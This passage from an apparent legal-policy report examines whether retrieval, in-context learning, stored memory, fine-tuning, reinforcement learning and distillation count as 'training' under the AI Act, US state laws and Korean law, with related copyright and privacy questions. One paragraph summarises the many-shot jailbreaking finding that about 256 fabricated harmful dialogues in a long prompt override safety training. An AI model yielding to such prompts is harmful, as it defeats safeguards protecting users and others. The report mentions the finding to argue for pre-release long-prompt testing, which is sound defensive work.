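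Webmail fits these categories badly, because messages stay on the provider's server after the customer has read them. An unopened message is clearly in electronic storage. Once the customer opens it, transmission is over, so it remains in electronic storage only if the provider is keeping it as a backup. Otherwise the provider is storing a customer's data, like the company with the payrolls, and the police may need only a subpoena. The Act's ban on breaking into other people's messages also covers only those in electronic storage, so it might not apply to a spouse who breaks into the account and reads messages the recipient has already opened.

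Courts have disagreed about whether an opened email left on a server is a "backup" under the Stored Communications Act. The Ninth Circuit held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that it is, since the customer may need to download it again. A federal court in Illinois disagreed about webmail in *United States v. Weaver* (2009), reasoning that the server often holds the only copy, which can't be a backup of itself. In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), a woman had guessed the answers to her father-in-law's security questions and read his Yahoo messages after he admitted to an affair. The South Carolina Supreme Court found that the opened messages were not in electronic storage, so the Act gave him no claim. The Fourth Circuit held in *Hately v. Watts* (2019) that opened webmail is in electronic storage.

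The 180-day rule failed in another way. It contains no technical terms and anyone can apply it by counting days, but the reason for it went out of date. Storage was expensive in 1986 and people cleared out their mailboxes, so a message that had sat with a provider for six months looked abandoned, or at least more like an ordinary business record in somebody else's files. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it offered a free gigabyte of storage, while Hotmail gave its free users two megabytes. People stopped deleting messages. A five-year-old message is now likely to be there because its owner wanted to keep it or had no reason to delete it, yet the rule gives it less protection than an advertisement that arrived today.

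The Sixth Circuit fixed part of the problem in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), which held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email even where the Act does not. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to abolish the 180-day distinction, but the Senate never passed the bill. Not all reformers blame technical detail itself, and the legal scholar Paul Ohm has defended surveillance laws that name specific technologies.

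Assumptions about cost and habit are hard to notice while they are still true. A legislature might now require developers to file a report within 30 days of every training run. That would seem reasonable for runs that take months and cost millions, but the rule would also cover the recruitment tool that updates its weights on each batch of CVs. If the tool handled 40 batches a day, its operator would owe 40 reports a day, and the regulator would need staff to read them.

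## Retrieval and in-context learning

An engineer can improve a language model's answers without changing its parameters by connecting it to a collection of documents, showing it worked examples, or letting it save notes and reread them later. A definition of training based on fitting parameters excludes all three techniques. A definition based on learning might include some of them, since engineers call what a model does with worked examples "in-context learning".

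### Retrieval, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers questions from its 300 pages of clinical guidelines. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) divides the work into an indexing phase, done before anyone asks a question, and a generation phase, done for each question.

Indexing starts with splitting the guidelines into chunks small enough to fit into an input. The pipeline in *Continually self-improving AI* keeps paragraphs whole where it can, then sentences, then words. Splitting can separate a fact from its context. A chunk that reads "do not exceed 5 mg a day" is dangerous if the drug's name was in the previous paragraph. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a remedy called late chunking, in which a model reads the whole document before the software divides it.

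An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, the chunk on penicillin allergy might get (0.8, 0.2) and the chunk on visiting hours (0.1, 0.9). The index is a database that stores each vector next to its text.

A nurse asks what to give a patient who reacts badly to penicillin, and the same embedding model turns the question into a vector, perhaps (0.9, 0.1). A common similarity score multiplies the corresponding numbers in the question and chunk vectors and adds the results. The allergy chunk scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the visiting hours chunk scores 0.18. The software fetches the highest-scoring chunks, sometimes after another model has reranked them, and adds them to the input alongside the question.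 The language model then writes its answer from the whole input.

No weights change at any step, even when the hospital replaces a guideline and the software embeds the new chunks. Some organisations do fine-tune the embedding model on their own questions and documents so that it ranks chunks better. That is training under any of the definitions, although it changes only the part of the system that finds documents.

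### In-context learning

A shop might show a model twenty complaints, each labeled "refund" or "repair", followed by an unlabeled one. The model usually supplies a sensible label, although nobody has trained it on the shop's categories.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made in-context learning famous. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with dozens. On two-digit addition, examples raised its score from 76.9% to 100%. The trivia examples were about other questions, so they can't have taught GPT-3 the answers. They more likely showed it what kind of answer to give, so the seven-point gain came mostly from knowledge already in the weights.

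Longer prompts can give a model new information. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Almost all of its information about the language came from the prompt.

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 could predict a numerical output after seeing example rows of inputs and outputs in the prompt. Without any gradient updates, the models rivalled standard methods such as random forests, which are fitted to the data. A taxi company could therefore fit a fare formula to ten past trips or paste the same trips into a prompt, and get similar fares. The AI Act classes the trips as training data in the first case and input data in the second.

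### Stored memory

A system with stored memory writes some of what happened in one session to a file or database and retrieves it in later sessions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) surveys several designs. One extracts routines from past web-browsing tasks and supplies them when a similar task comes up. Another tags each note with keywords, links it to related notes and revises old notes as new information arrives.

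The method that the paper itself proposes, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short written entries and edits it after each task. The researchers found gains over strong baselines of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE for Vietnamese education, reduces the method to two equations:

P(t+1) = Apply(P(t), Δ(t)) and φ(t+1) = φ(t)

P is the playbook, Δ is the latest set of edits, and φ is the model's weights. The playbook changes after every interaction, while the weights stay fixed. A regulator applying the AI Act's definition of training data would look only at the second equation, although the first contains everything the system has gained from experience.

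An agent can also store the same experience in weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that has to condense its history whenever it no longer fits in the input. In one version, the agent writes a summary and carries it forward as text. In the other, it writes question-and-answer pairs, which the system uses to fit a small set of temporary extra weights, and no text is carried forward. A user might not notice the difference, but only the second version involves fitting parameters.

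### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

Direct comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning don't show that either is always better. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required some inference. A model fine-tuned on the fact that Anna is Ben's mother may fail to say who Anna's son is. With matched data, in-context learning could generalise more flexibly, though fine-tuning sometimes handled such reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure.

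The researchers also had models draw inferences in context and added these to the fine-tuning data, which helped the fine-tuned models generalise. A developer who does this turns the results of in-context learning into training data, so a data disclosure that listed only the original documents could be incomplete.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules, so that the models' earlier training could not help them. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings like those the models had seen, and the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar ones. The results of in-context learning also varied much more between models of different sizes and families. The same prompt may therefore help much more in one product than in another.

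*Continually self-improving AI* compared retrieval with further pre-training on a collection of 265 articles and books. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered about 39% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly without help. Further pre-training on a large amount of synthetic text generated from the collection raised the score to 56%. Retrieval alone raised it to 60%, and the two together raised it to 63%. A law that applied only to training would cover the further pre-training but not retrieval, which produced the larger gain.

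Evolving a prompt can also compete with reinforcement fine-tuning. GEPA, a 2025 method, has a model read records of its failed attempts and rewrite its instructions. It beat a standard reinforcement learning method by up to 20% with up to 35 times fewer attempts. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that GEPA surpasses reinforcement learning in certain scenarios. A practical drawback of prompts is that the model has to process them again for each request, while a fine-tuned model carries the change in its weights.

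### The hidden gradient descent hypothesis

Some researchers think a model that reads examples is in effect training itself, which would give a lawyer an argument that prompts do fit parameters. The taxi formula shows the idea's appeal. Its weight was 1, and one update on the 2-kilometre, €6 trip raised it to 1.8, so the predicted fare for 3 kilometres became €5.40. The company could get the same number without changing the weight by adding a correction to the old prediction of €3. The correction is 0.1 (twice the learning rate) × 4 (the error on the example) × 2 (the example's distance) × 3 (the new distance) = €2.40. It uses the stored example, weighted by how strongly that example relates to the new case.

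Attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input, has a similar form. It compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up their contributions, weighted by how well they match. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues worked out this correspondence and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. In their experiments on real tasks, in-context learning resembled explicit fine-tuning in several respects. Other theorists proved that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could carry out gradient descent internally.

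Ordinary models may not learn in context by gradient descent, even though a network could. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that earlier experiments had used models trained specifically to learn in context, and that some proofs relied on hand-built weights unlike those of real models. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, which was pre-trained on natural text. The two processes changed the model's outputs differently, and the gap varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. They concluded that the equivalence of the two processes was still an open hypothesis.

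*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found a flaw in the evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent. Untrained networks, which can't learn in context, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained models, so high scores proved little. Information also flows differently in the two processes. When a model reads a prompt, the computation in its early layers doesn't depend on the later ones, whereas a gradient update to an early layer does.

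The legal argument is weak even if the hypothesis is right. Article 3(29) of the AI Act concerns the system's "learnable parameters", which are stored numbers that someone could inspect, and a prompt does not change them. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court consulted old patents to decide whether a machine could "store" numbers using a number generator. A court that had to decide how attention works before applying a reporting duty would have a harder task, because the experts still disagree.

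### Applying the definitions

The table applies the types of definition in force or proposed. It assumes that the stored notes remain text.

| Technique | Fitting parameters (AI Act) | Learning (BIS draft, CPPA) | List of activities (AB 2013) | Undefined word (Connecticut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | No | Probably not, though one CPPA example may cover updates to the collection | Not listed, but testing is | Probably not |
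| In-context learning | No | Arguably yes | Not listed, but testing is | Probably not |
| Stored memory | No | Arguably yes | Not listed, but testing is | Unclear |

BIS's phrase "learns from data using computing power" fits a prompt with worked examples well. Retrieval fits less well, because a model that looks up a dose needn't get any better at finding the next one. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, took a similar view in its comment on an EU case about Google's chatbot, writing that in retrieval the use of data "does not generally form part of the learning process". Stored memory fits best, since last week's tasks make the system better at this week's. A company could object that BIS wrote "an AI *model* learns", and that if the playbook improves while the model stays the same, the system has learned rather than the model.

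The CPPA's definition does not offer this way out because it refers to a "technology" that undergoes training. The phrase "is taught to generate a desired output" fits the shop's use of twenty labelled complaints fairly well, and "iterating the datasets fed into ADMT" could describe a lender's monthly updates to its retrieval collection.

Whether putting examples in a prompt counts as training may matter little in practice. If a lender puts 50 past loan files into the prompt of a tool that decides applications by itself, the regulations require a risk assessment either way, because the lender is using the tool to make significant decisions.

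AB 2013 counts testing as training, so a developer that tries out a retrieval feature on a newspaper archive before launch has arguably trained on the archive and must describe it. After launch, the chatbot can quote the same archive to customers every day without triggering that duty.

### Five million long prompts

Broad wording also makes computation hard to count. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, needs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 10¹² weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process a prompt of a million tokens. Five million such prompts take about 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training computation above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.

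The estimate is rough. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the square of the prompt's length and could take more computation than everything else in a plain design. Real services often use far less computation because they save and reuse the processed form of text that many prompts share, and because many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

A company with 50,000 employees who each sent one such prompt every working day would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Probably no one would call that a training run. The model is the same after the last prompt as it was before the first, so a regulator has no new model to evaluate and no date on which the run ended. Even under BIS's wording, the natural reading is that the company carried out five million separate processes of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, because nothing connects one employee's prompt with another's.

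The answer is less obvious if all five million sessions add entries to one shared playbook, because the work then produces something that lasts, and the final session may go much better than the first. Computation would still be a poor measure of the company's gain. Most of it would go to rereading, and an expert might achieve as much with almost no computation by typing ten good pages of instructions in an afternoon.

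### Copyright in retrieved text

Copyright law can apply to retrieval without a definition of training, because it covers copying and retrieval copies works. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, released as a pre-publication version in 2025, describes two arrangements, both of which involve reproduction. A developer may copy material into a database beforehand, as in the original retrieval-augmented generation system, which used Wikipedia, or the system may fetch web pages when a user asks. Some copies may be too short-lived to count under US law, but many chat systems save conversation histories, which can include the retrieved text.

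American courts then ask whether the copying was fair use, which depends partly on whether it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. The US Copyright Office considers that training a general model on large and diverse data will often be transformative. It treats retrieval separately because the system selects a specific work for its relevance to a question. Retrieval is less likely to be transformative when the answer summarises or abridges a work, such as a news article, than when it links to the work.

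The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked in October 2026 to file a brief in the newspapers' case against OpenAI. According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the brief argues that training was probably fair use and that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The brief is advocacy from a non-party, and the judge had not decided whether to accept it when Rijo's report was published.

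The advisory opinion in Europe's first generative AI case at the Court of Justice draws the line in nearly the same place. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, alleges that Google used its articles both to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. EU law gives press publishers a right over the "online use" of their publications. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court that retrieval is an online use of a press publication and that training is not. Szpunar also found nothing to support the assumption that Gemini was trained on the articles, but thought the chatbot had presumably used them in its answers. This difference in evidence will probably recur in other cases, since outsiders can see what a chatbot quotes but rarely what it was trained on.

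Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini can infringe through answers that let readers skip the article or through scraping past a paywall. The facts in an article remain free to use. The legal opinion Rijo describes doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

The Delhi High Court also considered training and retrieval separately but found for OpenAI on both. Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* reports that the court, in an interim order of July 2026, held that storing the news agency ANI's material to train ChatGPT was fair dealing. The court found that the retrieval answers did not infringe either, because they were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. ANI has challenged the order, arguing that the judge imported the American idea of fair use into a statute that provides only for fair dealing,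 according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

Japanese law depends less on which technique a developer uses. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows people to use works for purposes such as data analysis, provided they don't aim to enjoy the expression in them. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* explains that an expert council issued guidance in 2024 so that the public need not wait for court decisions to accumulate. Teaching material from AXIES, a Japanese university association, reproduces the government's examples of uses that fall outside the exception. They include deliberately overtraining a model so that it produces works similar to its training data and feeding works into a retrieval system for the same purpose, so a developer with that purpose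 can't qualify for the exception by switching from one technique to the other.

Lawsuits over retrieval products raise similar questions about copying. Perplexity has asked a judge to narrow CNN's case against it, arguing that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. Reddit can proceed with claims that Perplexity and a scraping company wrongly took its posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Neither dispute, as reported, depends on the meaning of "training".

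### "We don't train on your data"

Privacy promises often depend on the word "training". The US Copyright Office quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. That wording covers only training, though someone who opts out might reasonably think the company will make no further use of what they typed.

Suppose an insurer promises that its chatbot will never train on customers' data. A customer mentions a diagnosis of depression, and the system saves the conversation. Seven months later, it retrieves the passage when the same customer asks about life cover. The model's weights haven't changed, so the promise is literally true. The customer would probably still feel deceived, and under American consumer law the test for such claims is how a reasonable consumer would understand them. Under Connecticut's notice requirement,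 the insurer could truthfully state that it doesn't use personal data to train large language models. In the EU the promise would make little legal difference, since the GDPR covers any processing of the diagnosis.

Retrieval has its own privacy risks. An answer can repeat stored text word for word. If a whole company shares a collection, a note about one employee may appear in an answer to another unless the software checks permissions. Deletion has to include the embeddings as well as the text, because researchers at Cornell University showed in 2023 that they could recover 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings alone.

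If a customer wants to be forgotten, the insurer can still delete their data much more easily when it has only stored the conversation, because deleting training data does not remove its effect on a model's weights. A more useful promise would specify how long the insurer keeps conversations, who can see them, and whether later answers draw on them.

### Rules for inputs and stored text

The best argument for excluding these techniques from "training" is that a wider definition would cover too many people. Anyone who pasted a spreadsheet into a chatbot could become a trainer with documentation duties. The Supreme Court rejected Noah Duguid's reading of the autodialler definition partly because it would have covered virtually every mobile phone, and a court would have similar reasons to resist a reading of "training" that covered every prompt.

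Legislators require developers to document training data because nobody can look at a model's weights and see what went into them. Prompts mostly don't have this problem, since a regulator can read a playbook or a document collection if the company keeps it. *DeepEdu-F* makes the same point from an engineering perspective, noting that ACE confines adaptation to "inspectable context".

Other rules, including copyright and data protection, already govern much of this area. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Retrieved documents fit the definition of input data well. If the hospital's assistant were a high-risk system and its guidelines were ten years out of date, Article 26 would be a more natural basis for a complaint than any rule on training.

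This arrangement leaves a gap for duties based on what a model can do. "Many-shot Jailbreaking", a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that a long prompt can override safety training. Five invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions had no effect, but 256 of them worked consistently. A developer that tests a model only with short prompts would miss this, and a duty triggered by a training run would not be triggered again when a customer discovered it. Calling the 256 dialogues "training" would not help much, because the person who typed them is unlikely to file a report. It makes more sense to require the developer to test with long prompts and realistic document collections before release.

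Stored memory is the hardest to leave out of a definition of training. A playbook of lessons that thousands of customers share for months is more like a new version of the product than like a prompt. A developer can store the same lessons as text or as extra weights, and if only weights trigger a legal duty, the developer has a reason to choose text.

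## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation under compute thresholds

Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation all change or create weights, so they count as training even under a definition based on fitting parameters. But the heaviest duties on general models apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laws differ on which operations count toward that total, and on who bears the duties when one company trains a model and another trains it further.

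### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight in a model. Training a dense model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and four to work back from the error to the gradient. The total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A bank that fine-tuned the same model on 10 million tokens of customer letters would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one part in 330,000.

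Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. One layer of a model might hold a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers. The add-on is two thin tables, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which multiply to the shape of the original but together hold only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. This saves a great deal of memory but much less computation. The program still runs the whole model forwards and passes the error back through it, and skips only the step that works out changes to the frozen weights, about a third of the total computation. The number of weights that change is therefore a poor guide to the computation a law would count.

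The gains from fine-tuning are usually narrow. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compare three families of language models before and after fine-tuning, including one fine-tuned on mathematics by its developers. In each case, fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original training computation and markedly raised test scores on particular tasks. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the pre-training computation, and some uses less than 0.01%. According to the research they cite, fine-tuning mostly improves abilities that the model already has.

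### Attempt, grade, update

Reinforcement fine-tuning updates a model using a grader's scores, so nobody has to write out a good answer. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores one point, the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The program then makes the words of each attempt more or less likely in proportion to the result. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers look for problems of medium difficulty.

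If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long, writing all eight takes about 16,000 FLOP per weight and updating on them takes about 48,000. For a dense model with 10¹² weights, one round on one problem takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer might instead have the model write 80 attempts and train only on the best eight. Writing would then take 160,000 FLOP per weight, more than three times as much as updating, so the total depends heavily on whether the law counts the writing.

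A small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model a lot. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), this training took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training.

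### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose a teacher with 10¹² weights generates 10¹² tokens of worked solutions, and a student with 10¹¹ weights trains on them once. Generating the solutions takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 6 × 10²³, so generation uses most of the compute. Training the teacher may have taken a hundred times as much as both steps together.

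Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models in one experiment matched undistilled ones with 60% less computation. In a more extreme case, developers made a small model called MiniMA from LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less computation. These comparisons don't account for abilities the distilled model (the student) lacks, and students are usually weaker than the models they learn from (their teachers). Distillation still matters for a threshold because it can give a model trained with little compute many of the abilities of one trained with much more, and the company that trains the student need not be the one that paid for the teacher.

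### How developers divide their computation

Pre-training once accounted for nearly all the compute used in training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI increased pre-training compute by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then shifted towards adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

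If a developer started from R1-Zero's 3.75% and kept pre-training the same, one tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pre-training, and a second would make it nearly four times as large as pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the trend toward more reinforcement learning makes economic sense. The paper fits a formula to models trained for the study and uses it to find the best division of any budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, although for large budgets this is an extrapolation.

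The clearest figures come from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model, until post-training used more computation than pre-training had. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* states that this later model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a secondary account of a chart that Cursor released, puts Cursor's own share of the total computation at 85%. Some of that share may not be reinforcement learning, since Moonshot's statement about the previous version, reproduced in Willison (2026), also mentioned Cursor's "continued pretraining". Cursor is unusual because it builds on another developer's model and specialises in one kind of work, so its figures show how large a modifier's share can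 become, but not how Google or Anthropic divides its budget.

The published 3.75% share for R1-Zero appears to compare chip-hours, while legal thresholds are set in operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that developers use 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating attempts at tasks. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero's share would be closer to 2% when measured in FLOP.

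### The European count

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. According to a recital, the total includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

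The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The indicative test is whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The model must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks, so one that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computation its training used.

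The guidelines also settle many questions about what to count:

| Computation | Counted towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Updates to the model's own weights | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
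| Training a separate model that scores attempts | No |
| Evaluations that don't improve the model | No |

The distilled student with 10¹¹ weights would count as 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, however much compute went into training its teacher. If the developer published the teacher's solutions, the figure would drop to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

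It is less clear how much reinforcement learning computation counts for smaller models. When a model doesn't pose systemic risk, the guidelines count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer who has a model write 80 attempts and trains on eight could argue that most of the computation used to write them didn't contribute directly to the updates. The developer would still have to count all 80 when working out whether the model had passed 10²⁵. Providers may also estimate within a margin of 30%, so one that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have passed the threshold.

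For the original provider, a model has one lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of that lifecycle, even after release. A provider whose model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP must therefore keep counting its training compute.

A company that modifies another provider's model, known as a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed number would have favoured people who modify small models. A modifier has to document only its own changes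 and new training data, according to the Commission's published answers to common questions. It can be unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's interface, and the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

### American and Korean counts

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute does not define "material."

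New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had a separate rule for distilled models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. At that price, $5 million would buy 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a distilled model could have qualified with a twentieth of the usual amount. The price of computation falls over time, however, so larger distilled models would have stayed under the $5 million threshold each year.

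The distillation clause never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed a bill that repealed and replaced it, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions almost word for word and doesn't mention distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes other changes that bring the Act closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million a year for the largest developers. Companies now have one set of definitions across the two states, but the only clause that dealt with cheap copies of expensive models is gone. A company that distils its own frontier model still has duties because of that model, but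 an unrelated company that distils it may have none.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of a frontier model and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes risk-management duties for AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a threshold that the government sets by decree. The decree puts it at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions about the technology and the risk that must also be met. The Korean text refers to computation used for 학습, an ordinary term that can mean either "learning" or "training". The term is therefore ambiguous in the same way as BIS's "learns", although the compute threshold again makes this matter less.

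Two abandoned American measures counted compute differently. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned models, but only if they started from one of those models and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. BIS's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

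### One model, two developers

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases the weights. An unrelated company B then adds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which would be enough for nearly 800 million rounds of eight attempts on a dense model with 10¹² weights. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and B's contribution is 83% of A's.

In California the result is a frontier model, because the definition counts both the original run and the later reinforcement learning. But SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. B has used 5 × 10²⁵, half the required amount. A has used 6 × 10²⁵ and has never trained a frontier model. On the natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report a safety incident for this frontier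 model. A would have been covered if it had done all the training itself.

California's attorney general could argue for a wider reading. The person must have used enough computing power to meet the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and those specifications include the rule that adds the original run. A's compute would then count toward B's total. But this reading would give the words "the person has used" almost no effect, and it would cover people whom the legislature surely wanted to exclude. If A's model had taken 9.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a university laboratory fine-tuned it with 2 × 10²³, the laboratory would become a frontier developer for contributing 0.2% of the total. The narrow reading excludes both the laboratory and B.

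New York copied California's wording, so its law has the same problem. Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of the model. A court would have to decide what the quoted phrase describes, much as the Supreme Court did with the definition of an autodialler. B is a frontier developer if the phrase describes the computing power that went into the model, but not if it describes the computing power B itself used.

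The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, would have provided that the original developer doesn't become a frontier developer when an unaffiliated person modifies its model. The modifier would have become one if it met the definition's requirements "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The enacted Act includes neither provision. The two provisions would have made A's position clear, but B's would still have depended on the phrase about computing power.

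The AI Act covers B for a different reason. A's model passed 10²⁵ during its first run, so A already has the duties for systemic risk. B has used more than 2 × 10²⁵, a third of A's computation, so B becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the guidelines, this model is also presumed to pose systemic risk, and B must notify the Commission.

| Law | A's original model | The model after B's work |
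|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | Systemic risk; A has the duties | Systemic risk; B has duties for the modified model |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Below the threshold | Frontier model, but B is probably not a frontier developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Below the threshold | Frontier model; B is arguably a frontier developer |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Below the threshold | Above the threshold, if the other conditions are met |
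| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Below the threshold | Probably not covered, because A's model wasn't |

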